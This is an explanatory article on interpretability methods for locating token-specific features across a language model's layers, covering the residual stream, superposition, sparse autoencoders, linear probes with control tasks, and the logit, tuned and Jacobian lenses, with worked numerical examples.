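# Scanning a language model layer by layer for features tied to specific tokens

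## What a scan measures: tokens, layers and the residual stream

A layer-by-layer scan is a way to find where a language model holds a particular piece of information. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make a prediction, it computes a long list of numbers for every word and revises that list dozens of times, layer by layer. A researcher picks some words, such as "school", "wait" or "I", records the numbers wherever those words occur, and looks for patterns that appear on the chosen words and rarely anywhere else. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. From 2016, researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained on each layer. Since 2023, many have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break the lists of numbers, called vectors, into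 a large set of separate directions.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process every word of the input in parallel. The model first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the input "The man on the bench", each word is common enough to be a single token in most models, while a rare word would be split into several. "The" and "the" are different tokens, so anyone scanning for "school" has to decide whether to include "School" too. A token's position is its place in the input, counting from zero, so "man" is at position 1 and "bench" is at position 4.

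For each token in the vocabulary the model stores a vector, and it looks up one vector per position. Older models add a second vector that marks the position. Current ones usually bring in word order during the attention step instead, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, note in their survey of the field. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model of 2020, has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between positions, and only forwards: the vector at "bench" can pick up something about "man", but the vector at "man" never receives anything from "bench". The feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds to it:

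x(l+1, i) = x(l, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

Here x(l, i) is the vector at position i as it enters layer l, a(l, i) is what attention adds there, and m(l, i) is what the feed-forward network adds after attention. The equation omits a rescaling step that interpretability researchers usually ignore.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it by writing the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a model do this. A feature can therefore enter the stream at layer 5 and vanish at layer 21, in which case a scan of layer 25 alone will miss it.

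According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, the residual stream at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present. At the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token. The layers in between hold other information. When the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the researchers found "halfway" and "done" represented in its intermediate layers, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

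### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the residual stream. Its activation at a given layer and position is the dot product of the vector there with that direction, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose the stream had two dimensions instead of thousands. If the vector at "bench" after some layer is (3, 4) and the direction for the word "bench" is (0.6, 0.8), the activation is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

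Because layers only add to the residual stream, that 5 is the sum of separate contributions. If the token vector was (1, 1), attention added (2, 0) and the feed-forward network added (0, 3), their contributions are 1.4, 1.2 and 2.4. A scan over layers tracks this kind of running total, and a jump in it shows which layer wrote the feature.

The same toy example shows that a feature that isn't there can still have a nonzero activation if its direction overlaps with that of one that is. A second feature at right angles to the first, with direction (−0.8, 0.6), correctly has an activation of 0. But a third feature with direction (1, 0) has an activation of 3, even though the first feature alone accounts for the entire vector. This is one reason a scan needs an activation threshold, a value above which a feature counts as active.

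A single reading has to be identified by its layer, the part of that layer, the feature and the token, because changing any of the four may change the value. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a compact notation that lists all four, counting from zero. For example, 4:attn:429@2 is the value of the 430th SAE feature in the attention part of the fifth layer, at the third token, "on", of "The man on the bench".

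A scan can take its directions from neurons, which are a better choice than the coordinates of the residual stream. Individual coordinates have no reason to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. In this literature, a neuron is one unit in the middle of a layer's feed-forward network. It takes the dot product of the stream with its incoming weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function to get its activation, and adds its outgoing weights, scaled by that activation, back to the stream. (Many recent models also multiply by a second dot product, which works as a gate.) The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the space of neurons would generally change the model's behavior.

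### Neurons with several jobs

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. In the best-known case, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This is a problem for a scan because a neuron that is active on every "bench" may be just as active on text about tax law.

The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several features has been superposition. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a layer with n dimensions may represent many more than n features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) attributes this pressure to the model's need to distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. A high-dimensional space has room for a great many directions that are nearly perpendicular. If features outnumber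 neurons, a neuron's incoming weights will overlap with several feature directions, and the neuron will respond to each.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two, but they interfered with one another. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so one active feature gives each of its neighbours a false reading of about 31% of its own strength. The network's final step can subtract a constant and set anything negative to zero, which removes small false readings as long as few features are active together. Storing extra features this way therefore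 depends on each being rarely active, and most words and topics are absent from most sentences.

Researchers still dispute whether large language models do the same. *Representational Capacity* (2026) takes the millions of features that Anthropic researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 as direct evidence, because that many directions could not all be at right angles in a space with far fewer dimensions. That argument works only if each extracted direction is a feature of the model and not a product of the extraction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition as a hypothesis.

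In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to start the idea of superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that its early examples were misreadings. In this account, a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One that detected "iy", for example, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The first and last of these look unrelated, but each step follows from the one before. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on how many weak activations are counted.

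In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Among the conventional models, which have no experts, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. These results are compatible because a neuron can have one main function even if a single prediction depends on many neurons. The group has not yet tested the 90% estimate itself.

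Neurons also appear to be workable units in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject and found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. SAE features did no better. A scan today may therefore record either neurons or SAE features, and the researcher has to check what else each candidate is active on.

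### Three meanings of "token-specific"

A feature can belong to a token in different ways, and papers do not always say which one they have in mind.

It may be active when the model reads the token. A feature of this kind for "bench" has a high activation at position 4 of the example sentence, and at most other places where the word occurs. Such features are common. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), a study of what SAEs learn, found that *Tokenized SAEs* (2025)

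It makes sense for the modified networks that give the study its name to handle single tokens separately, because one token alone could activate 76% of the features examined. The most common tokens each had their own feature, while rarer tokens shared features.

A feature may instead push the model to write the token next. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the two cases using only the weights. Comparing the direction a feature reads with the vectors of the input tokens shows which tokens activate it. Comparing the direction it writes with the matrix that produces the output scores shows which tokens it makes more likely. These two sets of tokens can be completely different. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output both for a question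 about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has a single effect on the output. Across the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

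The token may also only mark the position where someone took the measurement. By the time the model reaches "bench", attention may have carried over the fact that the subject, "man", is singular, which the model will need if a verb follows. A feature for singular subjects would then be active at "bench" without having anything to do with benches. Some researchers deliberately use tokens to find features like this. Zhang and colleagues' ReasonScore ranks SAE features by how often and how strongly they are active around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The words helped locate features for things like uncertainty and exploratory thinking.

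From here on, unless otherwise noted, "token-specific" has the first meaning: active when the model reads the token and rarely elsewhere. Some features fit none of the three descriptions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* points to features that direct attention and match no recognisable token on either side. A scan built around words will tend to miss them.

### The scan as a procedure

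Details vary from one study to the next, but a full scan runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose the target tokens, and choose contrast text in which they are absent or rare.
2. Run the model on both and record the activation of every candidate neuron or feature, at each layer and position of interest.
3. Apply an activation threshold, so that each reading becomes either "active" or "not active".
4. Rank the candidates by precision and sensitivity.
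5. Test the ones that survive, on new text and by changing them while the model runs.

Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall on the target token. Sensitivity is the share of the target's occurrences on which the feature is active. If a text contains "bench" 50 times and a feature is active at 60 positions, 45 of them on "bench", its precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and its sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%. Another feature, active at only 10 positions in the same text, all of them on "bench", has a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 20%, perhaps because it is active for park benches but not for judges' benches. Raising the threshold at which a feature counts as active can only lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged, and it usually raises precision, so both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

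Precision also depends on the contrast text. If "bench" occurred only 10 times, and the first feature kept the same sensitivity and 15 false activations, it would have 9 correct activations. Its precision would drop from 75% to 37.5%, with no change to the model. A feature therefore looks more precise when tested on text where the target word is common than on text where it is rare.

Published scans often use a shorter procedure. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of how to make models less abusive, ran a sequence of profane and derogatory terms through SAEs. At each layer, it took the five features with the strongest activations and, separately, the ten that were active on the most tokens. The researchers then read automatically generated descriptions of these features and discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving three to eight per layer for each approach. Neither ranking penalises features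 that are active on every English word, so the researchers had to remove those by hand.

Zhang and colleagues class this kind of ranking as a first-pass screen. It needs no extra training and takes little enough compute to run on large models. However, a strong activation does not prove that the model uses the feature, since a later layer may cancel it. The ranking also misses any feature that the scanned text does not activate.

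A scan of 30 layers with 16,000 features each compares 480,000 candidates with a single word, so some will match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper cites work in which probes, SAEs and even causal methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This could also happen in a token scan, because a network with random weights still assigns each token its own vector, so some direction in it will pick out "bench" too.

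## Classifiers trained on every layer, from 2016

The oldest way to scan a language model's layers uses classifiers called probes instead of neurons or SAE features. A researcher labels some words, for instance as singular or plural, and trains a probe to predict the labels from the vectors at one layer. If the probe also works on new examples, the vectors carry some information about the property, whether or not the model uses it. Training a separate probe on every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

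### The linear probe

The standard probe is logistic regression. To detect the token "bench", it takes the residual-stream vector x at one layer and position and computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the token is "bench", w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vector at "bench" was (3, 4) and the direction for the word was (0.6, 0.8), which gave an activation of 5. Suppose training produces w = (1.2, 1.6), twice that direction, and b = −6. Then w · x + b = 10 − 6 = 4, and p is about 98%. p is above 50% whenever the activation is above 3. A linear probe therefore learns a direction and an activation threshold from labelled examples.

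The researcher runs the model over text with known labels and stores each vector with its label. Training then adjusts w and b, but not the model's own weights, to minimise the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. For a property with more than two values, such as part of speech, each value gets its own w and b, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

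A probe's accuracy is informative only on examples outside its training data, and for words even that may not be enough. If "bench" occurs in both the training and the test text, the probe can memorise its label. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes models for the characters in a word. To prevent this memorisation, it divides the words into three groups and tests each probe on a group absent from its training data.

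Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used the probes on image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probes' error was 99% on the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%. Two teams working on language introduced the same idea independently in 2016, according to Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019).

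A later layer of such a network cannot contain more information about the image than an earlier one, because the network computes the later layer from the earlier one. Alain and Bengio explain that the error falls because the layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it. In a transformer, attention can also add information to the vector at a single position. Alain and Bengio also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training it. Its random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%, so a good score at some layer may not reflect anything the network has learned.

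### Expected layers and the idea of a pipeline

The best-known curves for language came from BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Unlike the models described so far, BERT lets attention copy information in both directions, so the vector at a word can also draw on later words. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick tested the 24-layer version on eight labelling tasks, including part of speech, the grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

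They did not train one probe per layer in the simple sense. A probe confined to one layer can miss information that is spread over several or that the model has already discarded. They gave each probe a weighted mix of layers 0 to l instead, where layer 0 is the token vectors before any attention. The gain from adding layer l is

Δ(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

and the expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

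expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), summed from layer 1 upwards

If a probe on a three-layer model scored 80 at layer 0 and then 88, 90 and 92 at layers 1, 2 and 3, the gains would be 8, 2 and 2, and the expected layer would be (1 × 8 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 1.5. The calculation leaves out the 80 points scored at layer 0 and the 8 points still missing at layer 3.

Their second summary, the centre of gravity, uses only the probe with access to every layer. During training, this probe learns a weight s(l) for each layer. The weights add up to 1, and the centre of gravity is Σ l · s(l).

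By both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference. Older language software handled these in much the same order, with a separate program for each. The result encouraged the view that a model processes text in stages, with grammar in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. Grammatical information was also concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across nearly the whole network.

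But the two measures often placed the same task at different layers. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, because most cases are easy to guess from shallow statistics (89% of part-of-speech labels were correct at layer 0) and only the hard ones need the later layers. Individual sentences could also depart from the average order. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a city, and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

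Later work made the stages look less distinct. de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one and found that even information for part-of-speech tagging was spread over different parts of the network. They suggested combining layers instead of picking the best one. Bouwens (2026), in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, trained 128 probes on four current models to recognise 16 kinds of task from 215 prompts. Some kinds, such as spatial navigation, became readable in earlier layers than others, but the exact ranking depended on how the vectors were rescaled before training. The ranking from the default method had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the ranking from raw vectors and 0.101 with the ranking from vectors scaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore claims only a broad division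 into early, middle and late layers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn the task on its own. If the vectors preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn to predict anything that depends on that input, including things the language model never computed.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, which had 45 possible labels, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, so "bench" might be labelled an adverb everywhere it appeared. Since the labels are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

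The experiments used ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and has two layers that take context into account. On the first of these, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have got much of its score by memorising words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Some information may still need a flexible probe. On grammatical links, even after tuning for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers scored 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the simplest one.

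Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. These are the linear probe's results for part of speech, in percent, with an untrained network for comparison:

| Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes predict parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, where they do barely better than on an untrained network. But word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so its probe must get more of its accuracy from something else. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative to the common conclusion that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

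Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticised the control task for giving each word only one label, when a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best possible model for such a task only memorises, which makes the task unlike natural language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This number increases with the effort a probe needs to learn the labels as well as with its mistakes. They found that the measure did not need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

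Control tasks nonetheless remain in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy. Researchers now adapt them to whatever a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a vector from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.263 in the Qwen 2.5 model and 0.284 in the Llama 3.1 model. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful vector above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one.

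Someone searching for token-specific features wants information about word identity, so a high score on Hewitt and Liang's control task is useful in itself because it shows that a probe can distinguish the words.

### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) examined how far findings about BERT and its contemporaries hold for newer models. They probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The preprint was published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

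The researchers chose two properties of a word, its lexeme and its inflection. The lexeme is the word's dictionary entry, so "walk" and "walked" share one. The inflection is its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, so "walked" and "jumped" share one. Each model read whole sentences, and they took the residual-stream vector at the target word from every layer, using the last piece if the word was split. On these vectors they trained a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer of 64 units. The linear probe was ridge regression, which fits the labels as zeros and ones by least squares and needs no step-by-step training. The table gives the linear probe's percentage accuracy in English for three of the models, at five depths from the first layer to the last.

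| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT Base | Lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Lexeme | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
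| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Inflection | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |

Classifiers can identify inflection with at least 89.7% accuracy at all five depths in all the English models. Lexeme accuracy declines, though not steadily in the newer models. In Llama it recovers slightly after the first quarter, and in Qwen it peaks there. The steepest English decline is in DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, where accuracy falls from 91.4% to 30.9%. In Turkish, where a single word can take many forms, average accuracy falls from about 95% to about 25%.

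So a scan for a particular word should find it most easily in the early layers, though in a model like Llama a linear probe can still identify about three quarters of lexemes at the end of the network. In the middle layers, probes on the residual stream identified 60–90% of lexemes, compared with only 20–40% for probes on the output of attention.

Selectivity for inflection was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For lexemes it was far lower, never above 0.19 in English with the linear probe, and Li and Subramani conclude that the high early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. But part of the difference in selectivity comes from their control task, which gives each word form a random label. Predicting a lexeme also takes little more than recognising the form, so the two tasks will have similar scores even if the vectors identify every word perfectly.

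For inflection in the Llama model, selectivity rises from 4 points at the start to 52 a quarter of the way up. Accuracy rises by only 6 points, and the rest of the increase comes from the control task, where accuracy drops from 87% to about 45%. The vectors have changed so that the probe is much worse at telling individual words apart but can still read grammatical form as easily as before.

The decline in lexeme accuracy may also partly reflect the difficulty of the task. There are far more lexemes than inflections, and rare ones account for most of the errors, so Li and Subramani accept that difficulty could explain part of the gap. The model may also still encode a word that the linear probe fails to identify. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe identified 61% of lexemes and the probe with a hidden layer identified 90%. The second probe's selectivity was no higher, so it is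 unclear how much of its advantage came from memorisation.

### Choosing the best layer

Papers often report the layer where a classifier scores highest as the place where a model represents something. If researchers pick that layer by its test score, the score will be too high. Suppose a model has 32 layers, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 400 examples. Chance shifts each measured accuracy by about 2 points, so the best of 32 independent measurements would be around 84%. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller, but the top layer may still rank first by chance. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on separate validation data and then scoring only that layer on the test data.

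Choosing the best layer by its test score inflates that score, by amounts that vary widely. In networks trained on recordings of brain activity, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the final output turned out to be worse. The intermediate layer's advantage held up in 11 cases, but in the case with the largest advantage, an untrained copy of the network produced the same curve, so the advantage came from the architecture rather than training. In language models, *Character Information in Language Models* found a much smaller inflation, between 0.001 and 0.019.

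The best layer may change from one split of the data to the next, even when it is chosen by a sound procedure. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained probes on 444 programming tasks to predict, before a model wrote any code, whether its solution would be correct. Over 50 random splits, with the layer chosen using only the training data each time, layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times, so it is safer here to report a range of layers than a single one.

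### Word vectors that have seen no context

A curve can also mislead if it omits the score for the token vectors at layer 0. Readers may then credit the layers with information that those vectors already contained.

In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on the Llama-2 models to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from their names, and took the results as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. Their probes began at layer 1. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran the analysis on 39,585 of their places and 37,539 of their figures, adding layer 0 and static word embeddings. These embeddings give each word a fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur near, and names of several words got the average of their words' vectors. Barenholtz chose the layer for each language model using validation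 data from within the training set, which led to layer 24 of 32 for Llama-2-7B.

The table shows R², the share of the variation that the probe explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static embeddings (GloVe) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
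| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, all tokens averaged | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

More than half of what the probe recovers at layer 24 was therefore available before the model processed any context. The layer 0 baseline can look worse than it is, because most names consist of several tokens and the last one alone may be an uninformative fragment. For year of death, averaging all the name's tokens raises the layer 0 score from 0.31 to 0.52.

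Barenholtz found that most of what the layers add is coarse sorting, such as placing a town in the right country or a person in the right century. Guessing the average position of a place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude, better than Llama. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Some of Llama's remaining advantage over GloVe comes from working out which entity a name refers to. Barenholtz also tested static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles, so that each place or person had its own. These scored 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama on the same items.

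When a whole continent was left out of training, the probes for every set of vectors predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess would have. Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding cannot establish that a language model has an internal map, but does not conclude that models lack one.

The same comparison applies to more abstract properties. An earlier study of 25 language models found a direction that separates sentences about pain from matched controls, with AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00 at the best of many layers. Averaged static embeddings reached 0.85 to 0.88 on the same sentences.

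## Reading each layer in the model's own vocabulary, from 2020

A lens turns the vector at any layer and position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens. Unlike training a probe, this requires no labels, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a feature such as "bench" or "past tense" before looking at any layer.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the first such method, the logit lens, in 2020. It relies on two fixed operations that every language model performs after its last layer. A normalisation step rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, then gives each token a score, or logit, equal to the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector. The logit lens applies the same two operations to a vector from an earlier layer:

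lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(x))

Here x is the residual-stream vector after the chosen layer and U is the unembedding matrix. The final vector is x plus everything the later layers add, so decoding x directly amounts to setting those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

The vector at "bench" is again (3, 4), and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in U are (2, 1) for "in", (1, 3) for "was" and (3, −1) for "bench". A common form of normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, here 3.54, which gives (0.85, 1.13). The scores are 2.83 for "in", 4.24 for "was" and 1.41 for "bench", and softmax gives "was" a probability of 77%.

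"Was" is a sensible reading at "bench" because the scores are for the next token. A lens therefore finds features that push the model to write a specific token. Someone looking for features that are active when the model reads "school" can't just check whether "school" is at the top of the list.

To find the layers where a token becomes prominent, the researcher picks one position, ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer and follows the token's rank. Ranks are easier to compare between layers than scores, whose scale can change with depth. They also show a token rising before it reaches the top of the list. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token at rank 300 is already in the top 1%.

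In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement*, Kongmanee (2025) used two points on this curve: the layer where the correct token first reaches rank 1 and the layer from which it stays there. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 had to answer questions from three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer. The correct token usually reached rank 1 in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of the input rather than at the beginning or end, the token took more layers to settle on average, and GPT-2 was less accurate.

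Kongmanee adds that a poor reading from the logit lens does not show that a layer lacks the answer, because a probe might still decode it.

### Why early layers give poor readings

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer, which the transformer architecture doesn't guarantee. Because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the assumption tends to hold near the end of the model, but it becomes less reliable in earlier layers.

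Suppose an early layer holds the same information as the vector (3, 4), but rotated 90 degrees to (4, −3). The logit lens gives "bench" a score of 4.24 and "was" a score of −1.41. Later layers could rotate the vector back and predict "was" correctly, so the error comes entirely from how the logit lens reads the layer.

Belrose and colleagues found something similar in real models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, both from 2022, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on their example text, even when extended to keep the model's last layer in place.

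They also found that the lens favours some tokens whatever the input. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, for both the lens and the model's real output. They then calculated the KL divergence between the two averages, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits, while the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they used differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token that the lens favours everywhere will seem to be present at every position, so a high rank means little until the researcher has checked the token's rank on unrelated text.

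Belrose and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the stream. First, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest and are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. Second, even without these coordinates, the way the others vary together changes gradually with depth, which is one reason a feature's direction can differ between layers.

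### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' solution was to learn a correction for each layer. Before applying the logit lens, the tuned lens multiplies the vector by a matrix A(l) and adds a constant vector b(l):

tuned lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(A(l) · x + b(l)))

In the example, a matrix that turns (4, −3) back into (3, 4) would restore the correct reading. Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's output and the model's own final prediction, while the model stays frozen. Because the lens is trained to match that prediction rather than the correct answers, it isn't rewarded for learning things the model hasn't learned. Hewitt and Liang had identified the risk of probes doing this.

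On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth and was much less biased. A correction learned at one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it.

The training objective has a drawback, which became clear when Anthropic compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026. A lens trained to match the final output will show that output from the earliest layer where it can be predicted. On a question about the colour of a planet, where the model first had to work out that the planet was Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only lower in the list. In the first third of the layers, the learned matrix was close to the identity, so it changed almost nothing, and the advantage over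 the logit lens came from the constant b(l). Since b(l) is the same for every input, that advantage carries no information about the particular text.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens also uses one matrix per layer, but each matrix comes from measuring how small changes at that layer affect the end of the model.

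A Jacobian is a table of such effects. If a researcher increases coordinate k of the vector at layer l by a tiny amount, each coordinate of the final vector shifts a little, and the ratios of these shifts to the increase fill column k of the table. Because attention copies information forwards, a change at position i also affects later positions. The J-lens averages over all of them:

J(l) = average of ∂x(final, j) / ∂x(l, i), over prompts, positions i and positions j ≥ i

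lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(J(l) · x))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word when a direction is active with the direction's particular effect in that text. Averaging over many texts is meant to keep only the general tendency.

The researchers used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. Ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effects at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the result comes from the model's own local behaviour, not from training a decoder.

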